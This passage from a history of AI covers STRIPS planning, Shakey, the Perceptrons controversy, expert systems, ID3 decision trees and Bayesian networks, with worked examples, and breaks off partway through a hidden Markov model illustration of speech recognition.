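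Suppose there are three blocks. A and B are on the table, and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move a block onto another block or onto the table, which always has room. The block being moved and any block it is placed on must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
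| 1 | Move C from A to the table | C is on A; C is clear | C is on A | C is on the table; A is clear |
| 2 | Move B from the table to C | B is on the table; B and C are clear | B is on the table; C is clear | B is on C |
| 3 | Move A from the table to B | A is on the table; A and B are clear | A is on the table; B is clear | A is on B |

STRIPS used means-ends analysis to find a plan, as GPS had done. If the planner begins with "A is on B", it needs to move A onto B, but A is not clear. Clearing A becomes the new goal, and moving C to the table achieves it. So far this matches the plan shown in the table. But if the planner now puts A on B, it will have to take A off again to move B. Beginning with "B is on C" is no better, because putting B on C right away leaves A underneath both of them. The shortest plan interrupts work on one half of the goal to achieve the other. This puzzle, called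 the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman of MIT, became a standard test for later planners.

STRIPS keeps every fact that an action does not delete, so the table leaves out the fact that B stays where it is in step 1. This improved on an earlier problem solver by Cordell Green, which described actions entirely in logic. Green's system needed an explicit statement that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after every move it might have to prove again that a given box had not moved. The difficulty of dealing with everything an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem.

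The shortcut in STRIPS works only if the lists of deleted facts are complete, and Nilsson and Fikes saw that derived facts could make them incomplete. The program might infer from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and store that as a further fact. If one box then moves, the stored fact is wrong, but the action's list does not include it. They solved this by recording, for each derived fact, the basic facts on which it depended.

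STRIPS still used logic within each situation. In the blocks example, the planner can check a precondition by looking it up. STRIPS used a theorem prover, so it could also confirm a precondition that followed from several facts together. When the prover could not show that the goal held, the planner used the unfinished proof to identify what was missing and looked for an action that would supply it.

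### Shakey

A* and STRIPS both came out of SRI's work from 1966 to 1972 on a mobile robot called Shakey. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe it as an armless rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a laser rangefinder on top. A radio link connected it to a large computer. The robot moved among half a dozen rooms containing large blocks, which the team had painted so that the camera could make out their edges.

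STRIPS planned Shakey's actions. A plan to fetch a box from the next room might be to go through the door, go to the box and push it back, and each of these actions had its own ready-made routine. A search program planned the robot's route as a series of points that led around obstacles. The team developed several path-finding methods, including A*. The Computer History Museum notes that Shakey's surroundings were simple enough for basic searches, and that A* would also work in more complex ones.

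Real robots bump into things and lose track of where they are, so a correct plan can still fail. Another program, PLANEX, monitored each plan as Shakey carried it out. If something went wrong, PLANEX made a new plan from that point, reusing as much of the old one as it could. If Shakey was closer to the goal than expected, PLANEX took advantage of that. The team also replaced the particular objects in a plan with variables, so that a plan for one door could be used for another. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson called this "learning" in the title of a 1972 paper. It is learning in Mitchell's sense if it makes later planning faster, but it doesn't involve fitting weights to data.

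Edward Feigenbaum, who had studied under Simon, guessed that Shakey travelled less than a kilometre in total. He also said in 2015 that most robots in laboratories and companies still lacked the AI capabilities Shakey had in the 1970s. Both remarks seem fair. Few machines could combine seeing, planning and acting as Shakey did, but it could do so only in rooms its builders had arranged.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

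In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon proposed that physical symbol systems make intelligence possible in both programs and people. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. It has processes that create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the machine can then carry out. Haigh's examples in *The History of AI* include a thinking human and a computer programmed in Lisp, McCarthy's language for manipulating symbols.

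Newell and Simon hypothesized that a "physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "general intelligent action" they meant action of the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

"Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, so Newell and Simon were making a claim about people as well as machines. The hypothesis would be false if people, or any other generally intelligent beings, did not think by manipulating symbols. Newell and Simon compared it to the germ theory of disease, which remains important even though many diseases have other causes. The comparison is too generous to the hypothesis, because a claim of necessity allows no exceptions.

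"Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. This is much harder to refute, because one can always blame a failure on the machine's size or on how people organised it. Newell and Simon noted that physical symbol systems closely resemble general-purpose computers, so the claim is roughly that a big enough computer with the right program could be intelligent. It leaves open where that program comes from and does not require a person to write its rules by hand.

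A second hypothesis tied intelligence to search. On this view, having a problem means having a test that recognises a solution and a way of generating candidates. A symbol system solves the problem by generating expressions and changing them step by step until one passes the test. Because computing resources are limited, it needs heuristics to decide what to try. In chess, for example, a program can generate legal moves and easily test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

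Newell and Simon presented both hypotheses as empirical, and said that the first could turn out to be false. As evidence that symbol manipulation is sufficient for intelligence, they pointed to the many programs that had shown some intelligence at particular tasks. As evidence that it is necessary, they pointed to programs that modelled how people solve problems, and to the lack of any equally specific rival theory in psychology. Twenty years of specialised programs do show that symbol manipulation is enough for many separate tasks, but they are far from showing that it is enough for general intelligence. The evidence for necessity is weaker still, because much of it came from people solving problems they could talk through aloud, where thought looks most like manipulating symbols. Tasks such as recognising a face or catching a ball would have been a harder test.

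### Why A* was AI and Dijkstra's algorithm was not

In 1959, nine years before A*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a method for finding shortest paths. A* works the same way when its estimate, h, is zero. Hart and colleagues did not mention Dijkstra, but they noted that A* without an estimate was "essentially identical" to a method described in a review in the journal Operations Research. Operations research is the mathematical study of how best to schedule work and allocate resources. One of its central techniques, George Dantzig's linear programming, can find the most profitable mix of products for a factory to make with limited labour and materials. Haigh points out that nobody branded linear programming as AI, although it is very useful for problems too complex to search in full.

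The problems themselves do not explain the difference in labels, since Newell and Simon listed "operations research problems of scheduling and allocating resources" among the first tasks that AI researchers took on. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on the history of AI as a brand, Haigh concludes that the label had more to do with people, institutions and funding than with technical content.

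The A* paper is about paths through graphs, and it mentions artificial intelligence only in its authors' address, the Artificial Intelligence Group at SRI. Several prestigious journals rejected it before it appeared in one with "Cybernetics" in its title, an association McCarthy had wanted to escape. A small group of researchers decided what belonged in AI, and they left out neural networks. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

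There is a technical reason for calling A* AI, however. It guides its search with a heuristic, which is knowledge about the problem, while Dijkstra's method does not, and AI researchers of the time thought heuristics set their work apart from the rest of computer science. This explains why A* fitted into AI, but not why Dijkstra's method should fall outside it. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, teaches that method too, as "uniform-cost search", and remarks that theoretical computer scientists call it Dijkstra's algorithm. Haigh's conclusion seems right for cases like this one, though technical content clearly mattered as well, since a payroll program written at SRI would not have become AI.

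### The AI effect

Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or processed a payroll. Haigh thinks this distinction helps explain the AI effect, the tendency of tasks to stop being considered AI once they are solved.

Theorem proving, one of the standard examples of a success losing the AI label, does not quite fit that description, because the programs that succeeded were different from the one that had been called AI. Haigh cites the historian Stephanie Dick, who found that later theorem provers were far more capable than the Logic Theorist but used different techniques, and that their builders did not present them as AI or claim that they mirrored human thought.

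The first chess programs could barely complete a game. By the mid-1970s, according to Newell and Simon, programs had begun to compete with serious amateurs. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It chose its moves in much the same way as Samuel's checkers program, but it ran on specially built chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. McCarthy complained that year that he had hoped chess programs would reproduce human intelligence, and no person plays by examining millions of positions. Haigh writes that "we have collectively agreed that intelligence is not needed to play chess" rather than declare computers intellectually superior.

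AI researchers often describe the AI effect as moving the goalposts, and they have a point, because people had treated chess as a sign of intelligence for decades and changed their minds only after a machine won. But chess had mattered because early researchers expected that whatever allowed a computer to play a board game well would also help to automate many other kinds of thinking. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do little else. This gave people who had valued chess as a sign of general ability a good reason to stop, but not people who had defined AI as doing what takes intelligence in humans.

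The effect is also weaker among AI researchers than is usually claimed. Feigenbaum still called Deep Blue an "AI system" nearly two decades after the match. AI courses still teach A*, STRIPS-style planning and the look-ahead methods of chess programs, although all of them have worked for decades. It is mainly finished products that people stop calling AI. For example, A* now helps to produce driving directions, but few drivers think of their route as the work of AI.

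## How learning left AI and returned as a subfield, 1960 to 1990

Nils Nilsson, who helped design A* and STRIPS, started out in neural networks. His group at SRI worked on a learning machine called Minos until about 1965, then switched to symbolic AI. Other researchers made similar choices, and by the early 1970s "AI" mostly meant programs that reasoned with symbols. People who built systems that learned from data usually worked in other fields. Around 1980 learning became a major topic in AI again, but most of the new programs learned rules that people could read.

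### What a single-layer perceptron cannot compute

Many accounts blame the decline of neural networks on *Perceptrons*, a book that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published in 1969. People usually summarise it with one example, the exclusive-or function, which takes two inputs and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a perceptron has inputs x₁ and x₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, and answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

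| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the conditions in the middle two rows gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The top row requires that t is not negative, so 2t is at least t. Then w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t, which contradicts the bottom row. No weights meet all four conditions, so training cannot find them however long it lasts.

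Adding one more unit solves the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives an example in which both weights are 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an extra unit subtracts 2 from the sum when both inputs are 1. The four sums are then 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. Neural network researchers knew this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a good general method for training the earlier layers.

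Exclusive-or is also a poor summary of what Minsky and Papert proved. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a layer of units with fixed connections between the photocells and the adjustable weights, and one of these units could serve as the extra unit needed for exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert asked what such a machine can compute if each fixed unit is connected to only a small part of the image. One of their test tasks was parity, or telling whether the number of lit cells is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for two cells. They proved that computing parity requires at least one unit connected to every cell, however large the image.

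Another task was connectedness, or telling whether a figure is in one piece. A figure made of three long horizontal bars, one above another, shows why this is hard. At each end, a short vertical link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The figure is in one piece only if one link goes up and the other goes down. If both links join the middle bar to the same bar, the third bar is separate.

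Suppose no unit receives input from both ends of the bars. With both links up, the perceptron's weighted sum must not exceed the threshold. Turning either link down on its own must raise the sum above the threshold. Turning both down adds the two increases together, so the sum is higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece. The contradiction has the same form as the one for exclusive-or.

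Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer can solve both parity and connectedness with a simple program. The mathematician David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and Rosenblatt had wanted to model human perception. This reply is fair for parity but weaker for connectedness, because people separate figures from their backgrounds all the time, and Rosenblatt himself had listed that problem in 1962 among the most baffling obstacles to progress.

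None of these proofs applied to networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to such networks] is sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

### Whether the book killed the field

Cardon and colleagues describe Minsky and Papert's book as an excommunication, after which researchers abandoned neural networks and funders stopped paying for them. Papert later told this story ironically, as a fairy tale, in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert. In his version, cybernetics has two daughters, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants all the money of the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), and Minsky and Papert use a book to attack the natural sister on her behalf.

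The dates do not fit this story very well. Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers and found that two of the three main American neural network groups had already given up by 1965 or 1966. One was Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had a training method for single-layer networks and wanted one for networks with more layers. Widrow said that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, engineers were successfully using the single-layer method in antennas that learned to ignore jamming and in modems that adapted to each telephone line. Widrow was happy to leave neural networks to work on these applications.

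The other group was Nilsson's at SRI, led by Charles Rosen. Rosen recalled that research money was running out and that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them Lisp, and proposed the robot that became Shakey. Rosen took up to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the project, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

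Only Rosenblatt's group at Cornell kept going. He was working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, whereas ARPA could spend millions. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out. A Cornell colleague instead remembered the group losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year after Congress restricted defence money to research with a military use. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

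So the book came too late to start the decline. Minsky's arguments may have contributed, because he had been making them in public since the late 1950s and had consulted for the SRI group. But in 1981 he told an interviewer that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons until "our book put a stop to those". He also thought the book had been too thorough, because it had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students to do.

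Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official version, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks had to be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's growing institutional power. That seems right about networks with several trained layers, since nobody had proved anything against them. But Olazaran's thesis also maintains that technical superiority cannot explain how such a controversy ends, and his own interviews suggest that this is too strong. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all said that they could not train more than one layer. They would have had that problem even without Minsky and Papert's critique, and it lasted until backpropagation came into wide use in the 1980s.

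### Newell's splits

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen Newell (1983) lists dozens of either-or issues that divided researchers at one time or another. In his view, five of them, all dating from about 1955, separated AI from other attempts to mechanise intelligence, namely cybernetics and pattern recognition (the study of how machines can recognise things such as letters and spoken words).

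| Issue | AI | Cybernetics and pattern recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic material | Symbols and programs | Continuous quantities |
| Typical task | Solving problems | Recognising patterns |
| Source of ideas | Psychology | Neurophysiology |
| Emphasis | Performing a task well | Learning |
| Operation | One step at a time | Many units at once |

Newell recalled that until the early 1960s researchers with all sorts of combinations of views went to the same conferences. Samuel's checkers program both solved problems and learned, and cybernetics at first had no strong position on learning. By 1965 the separate issues had merged into a single division, although Newell could not name an event that marked the change. The symbolic researchers mostly ended up in computer science departments and the others in electrical engineering. In 1971 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided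 to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition. Newell thought that by almost any account the two groups should have been a single field.

AI researchers' view of computing also isolated them within computer science. Most computer scientists in the 1950s thought of computers as machines for handling numbers, and measured a program's work by how many multiplications it needed. AI researchers were proud that their programs proved theorems and played games without a single multiplication. A perceptron does little besides multiply and add, so researchers who saw computing as more than arithmetic had a reason to find neural networks unappealing even before anyone proved theorems about them.

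Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in this history, and that the issues were signs of what researchers believed rather than causes. His account does make the split look like a series of intellectual choices, and it leaves out who received funding. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI between 1964 and 1974, according to a figure Cardon and colleagues cite. Haigh adds in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competition or specific deliverables. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, gave it large sums, and later returned to its faculty. The heads of a few laboratories could therefore define the field by deciding what their own students worked on.

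### Textbooks without neural networks

Students elsewhere learned this narrower version of AI from textbooks, whose authors mostly came from the same few universities. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the major textbooks covered only symbolic methods. The most popular of the 1970s, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks. In its main rival (1983), Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences, writing of attempts to build learning programs from random networks that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

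One of the seven early AI textbooks on Haigh's list, Richard Duda and Peter Hart's *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973), does not fit this description. It is largely about statistical methods, and it teaches the perceptron's learning rule. Duda had worked on Minos at SRI. The book's inclusion suggests that the boundary was still somewhat open in 1973, at least at SRI.

Winston was interested in learning, despite his silence about it. His best-known program learned what an arch is from examples built with toy blocks. Some examples were arches, and others were near misses, such as one in which the two uprights touched. The program compared each near miss with its current description and added a condition that ruled it out. The result was a symbolic description: two uprights that do not touch, with something lying across the top. Learning from examples thus remained part of AI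 in the 1970s as long as the program produced symbolic descriptions.

### Pattern recognition as a separate community

In his lecture slides, Haigh describes neural networks as "rebranded" as pattern recognition and machine learning after their banishment from AI. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek gives pattern recognition a longer and more independent history. His *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020) traces today's machine learning methods to people who worked on pattern recognition from the 1950s on and had their own problems to solve.

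In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were trying to get a computer to tell a printed A from a printed O. The letters varied in size, position, angle and font, and the computer also had to handle examples nobody had anticipated. A chess program, by comparison, is given the exact position of every piece. Selfridge had the computer try different sequences of operations on the images and keep those whose results separated the As from the Os. He did not look for a perfect A that all the others resembled. The features that mattered were those that had been useful on earlier examples.

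By the 1960s, pattern recognition researchers had trouble comparing systems that different laboratories had built for different data, and explaining why their subject deserved its own conferences, jobs and funding. Mendon-Plasek argues that they solved both problems by using ideas from statistical decision theory and by distinguishing supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, from unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. One of those ideas was the loss function, which sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, and all three terms are still standard.

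This makes it hard to argue that pattern recognition was a refuge for people expelled from AI. At first, though, the two communities were not separate. Selfridge and Dinneen presented their work in a 1955 conference session on learning machines, where Newell also presented a plan for a chess program. The abstract of Mendon-Plasek's 2021 lecture on early ideas about creativity in machine learning credits Newell with observing that machine learning researchers had already splintered off by 1955. In Newell's own essay, the separation only begins around then and takes ten years. Newell's account fits the conference programme better, but Mendon-Plasek is probably right that the two groups were working on different problems from the start.

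### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Historians also disagree about whether AI itself declined in the 1970s. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, follows the usual account, in which every AI boom ends in a bust, and divides the years from 1956 to 1996 into two such cycles. Writers often date the first AI winter from 1974 to 1980. In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that would join the two. British funding for AI then dried up, and funders in other countries supposedly became more sceptical too.

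Haigh thinks this winter never happened. In 1973 the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, and one in eleven ACM members belonged to it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in books throughout the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

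Lighthill's influence is uncertain too. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. American funding changed for a separate reason. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried about military influence over universities and barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose.

Haigh's membership figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not fall, at least in the United States. They are weaker evidence about funding, because joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that their troubles dominate accounts of the period because their members gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Funding probably tightened at a few famous sites while the field as a whole grew. Neural networks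 did have a winter in those years, but it hardly shows in the membership figures because most people no longer counted them as AI.

### Expert systems and the cost of rules

Much of the growth came from a change of method. Early AI programs used general search techniques and contained little knowledge of any subject. From the late 1960s more researchers concluded that intelligent behaviour depends on knowing a lot, and Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford applied this idea to specialists' work. His first expert system, Dendral, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. A later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

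In one of Mycin's rules, if a bacterium has a certain reaction to a stain, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. Mycin worked backwards, as the Logic Theorist had done. To check for *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and then tried to establish their conditions, either from other rules or by asking the doctor. If another rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.5, it removed half of the remaining doubt:

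0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

Feigenbaum's group also removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the inference engine that applied them, so that other people could add rules about their own subjects. According to Haigh, a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote some rules, and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the expert what was wrong.

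The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. Its first version used 480 rules to turn a customer's order into a complete configuration of parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Writing the rules was slow. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan estimated that an expert and a knowledge engineer typically produced a few rules a day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Experts also often cannot explain how they reach their conclusions. Both problems gave AI researchers a practical reason to want programs that learned. Around 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared a specialist's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program had derived from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new cases, the specialist's rules ranked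 the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules did so about 97% of the time.

### Learning returns as symbolic AI

A July 1980 workshop on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon led to a book, *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach* (1983), which Michalski edited with Jaime Carbonell and Tom Mitchell. The subtitle suggests that not everyone already considered machine learning part of AI. In their introduction, the editors placed neural networks and statistical decision methods mainly in an early period of the field, followed by programs that learn symbolic descriptions and use existing knowledge.

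Herbert Simon's chapter, *Why Should Machines Learn?*, questioned whether they should. He argued that people learn very slowly, and each person has to start again because knowledge can't be copied from one head to another. A computer program can be copied, so once one machine can do a task, all of them can. It therefore seemed odd to him to make a computer learn something a person could program it to do. Simon made exceptions for programs that model how people learn and for programs that discover things nobody knows. He also gave a definition close to Mitchell's later one, in which a system learns if it changes so that it does the same task, or similar ones, better the next time.

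Simon's argument works only if somebody can write the program. Writing XCON took a lot of labour, and nobody knew how to write a program to recognise faces. The ease of copying also counts in favour of machine learning, because if one computer takes a year to learn something, the result can be copied to other computers without repeating that year.

Quinlan's program ID3 became one of the most influential products of this period. It began with a problem set in the late 1970s by Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had lost its funding after Lighthill's report. Given a chess ending with king and rook against king and knight, a program had to decide from features of the position whether the side with the knight would lose within a few moves. ID3 learned to do this from examples by building a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

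The main difficulty is deciding which question to ask first. ID3 chooses the one that removes the most uncertainty, which it measures with a formula from Claude Shannon's information theory. If a share p of the cases in a group have one outcome and a share q have the other, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Entropy is 1 if the group is evenly divided and 0 if all the cases have the same outcome. The information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

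In the earlier loan example, three of the six borrowers repaid and three did not, so the entropy starts at 1. ID3 could split the borrowers by how many payments they had missed, or by whether the instalments would take more than 30% of their income.

| Question | Answer | Repaid | Did not repay | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments? | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
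| Instalments above 30%? | no | 2 | 1 | 0.918 |
| | yes | 1 | 2 | 0.918 |

Asking about missed payments leaves an average entropy of 2/6 × 1 = 0.333, a gain of 0.667. Asking about the instalments leaves 0.918, a gain of only 0.082. ID3 therefore asks about missed payments first. The borrowers who missed none all repaid and those who missed two all failed to, so only the pair with one missed payment needs another question. One of them had instalments at 10% of income and repaid, while the other had 50% and did not. The question about instalments separates them, and the tree is complete:

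- No missed payments: lend.
- One missed payment: lend if the instalments take 30% of income or less, otherwise refuse.
- Two missed payments: refuse.

These rules sort all six cases correctly, as the fitted score did, and a loan officer can read them and object to them. But the method favours questions with many possible answers, a weakness Quinlan recognised. If the data included the borrowers' names, asking for the name would put every borrower in a separate group and give the maximum gain of 1, but the resulting rules would be useless for a new applicant.

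ID3 has features from both sides of Newell's division. Like a pattern recognition system, it learns from examples and classifies them, and it chooses its questions by counting frequencies. But it produces symbolic rules of the kind expert systems used, which is largely why AI researchers accepted it as their own. In 1986 the field got its own journal, *Machine Learning*, and Quinlan's main paper on ID3 appeared in the first issue.

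### The collapse of the expert system business

By then expert systems had become an industry. Startups sold rule-writing tools and consulting, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive computers built to run Lisp. Governments joined in because they were afraid of Japan, which had announced a large project to build a new generation of computers. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle.

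The expert systems business did not last. Haigh explains that companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional, but in 1989 DEC, the industry's showcase, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that many. Relational databases had reached the market in much the same way, through university research and startups, and they became standard, so expert systems did not fail only because companies sold academic ideas too early.

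Learning rules from data could have reduced the work of writing them, but people would still have had to check and update them. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator points out that commercial hopes drive AI booms, but the busts also affect research funding. Even Haigh, who denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, accepts that this later one was real and says it lasted two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Haigh adds that the decline may have been mainly American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea kept rising in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

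Some AI researchers had warned that this could happen. At the field's American conference in 1984, which was starting to feel like a trade show, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military project failed, the startups went under and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. In that event, he said, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

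## The turn to probability and data, 1985 to 2011

Many researchers renamed their projects after the bust, as McDermott had feared, but they also changed their methods. Over the next 25 years, probability and training data replaced hand-written rules in much of the work on language, vision and diagnosis. This change combined at least three developments, though people often describe it as a single turn to statistics. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, IBM's speech recognition, and neural networks trained by backpropagation began in different places and for different reasons, and only Pearl's networks clearly counted as AI from the start.

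### Bayesian networks

The expert system Mycin combined the strengths of its rules as if each were independent evidence, so when two rules responded to the same underlying fact, it counted that fact twice. Judea Pearl, a specialist in heuristic search at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought AI researchers were avoiding mathematics that already existed. Bayes' theorem, from 1763, shows exactly how a probability changes with new evidence. A History of AI's *Belief Propagation* traces Pearl's solution to a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart, in which neurons at several levels exchange messages to determine whether a smudged word is "FAR" or "CAR". Pearl realised that the messages had to be conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a symptom given a disease.

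A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. A table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of those influences. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, illustrates this with smoking, lung cancer and X-ray results. One arrow runs from smoking to cancer and another from cancer to the X-ray. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a clinic's patients smoke, that 10% of the smokers and 1% of the others have lung cancer, and that the X-ray is abnormal for 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. The probability of any combination is then a product of three numbers:

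P(smoking, cancer, X-ray) = P(smoking) × P(cancer given smoking) × P(X-ray given cancer)

For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Group | Patients | Abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with cancer | 200 | 180 |
| Smokers without cancer | 1,800 | 180 |
| Non-smokers with cancer | 80 | 72 |
| Non-smokers without cancer | 7,920 | 792 |

Before any tests, a patient has a 2.8% chance of cancer. Of the 1,224 abnormal X-rays, 252 belong to patients with cancer, so an abnormal X-ray raises the chance to 21%. If the patient also smokes, the chance is 50% (180 of 360). If not, it is about 8% (72 of 864). The same table also shows that an abnormal X-ray raises the chance that the patient smokes from 20% to 29%.

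The missing arrows matter as much as the ones in the diagram. Since no arrow runs from smoking to the X-ray, once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, knowing whether the patient smokes doesn't help predict the X-ray. A photocopy of the X-ray would have an arrow from the X-ray, not from cancer, so it would not change the diagnosis, and the network avoids Mycin's double counting. Missing arrows also reduce the number of probabilities the network needs. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations, but if no variable depends directly on more than three others, 240 probabilities are enough.

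Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* covered Bayesian networks. David Heckerman at Stanford used them in PATHFINDER, which diagnosed 60 lymph node diseases from 130 symptoms as accurately as the leading expert whose knowledge had gone into it. PATHFINDER used probabilities instead of rules, but it was still an expert system in the sense that a person had supplied its knowledge. Researchers developed most methods for learning Bayesian networks from data in the 1990s, when Daphne Koller of Stanford was among the most active in the field.

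This continuity helps explain why nobody doubted that Pearl's work was AI. His networks represented knowledge in a form people could read, and the links that led to a conclusion could be used to justify it. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who compared Pearl's contribution to what George Boole had done for logic. He added that within a few years leading researchers from both the logical and the neural network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach. Russell helped bring about the change he described, but Mitchell also considers the arrival of probability and statistics the main theme of machine learning in the 1990s.

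### Speech and translation at IBM

In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge. The standard examples "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" show why. In the first, "flies" is what time does, but in the second it belongs to the name of an insect. To tell the two uses apart, a program apparently has to know that there are fruit flies but no time flies.

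IBM's speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, managed without such knowledge. The company hoped in the 1970s that speech recognition would create a market for its mainframes. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Given a recording, it chose the words that maximise

P(words) × P(sound given words)

By Bayes' theorem, this product divided by P(sound) is the probability of the words given the sound. P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it. P(words) measures how likely somebody is to say those words at all, and the program can estimate it by counting how often one word follows another in a large collection of text. P(sound given words) measures how well the words fit the recording.

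The group used a hidden Markov model for the second part. In such a model, a process moves through a series of states that nobody can observe. The next state depends only on the present one, and each state produces observable results with fixed probabilities. In speech, the hidden states are the sounds a speaker is making, and the results are measurements of short slices of the recording.

A toy model of the word "so" has two states, the s-sound and the vowel. The word starts in the s-sound. After each slice it stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to the vowel with probability 0.4, and it must end in the vowel. A slice of the s-sound registers as a hiss 90% of the time and as a tone 10% of the time. For the vowel, the figures are 20% and 80%. The recording consists of a hiss, another hiss and a tone. The speaker may have changed to the vowel in the third slice or in the second:

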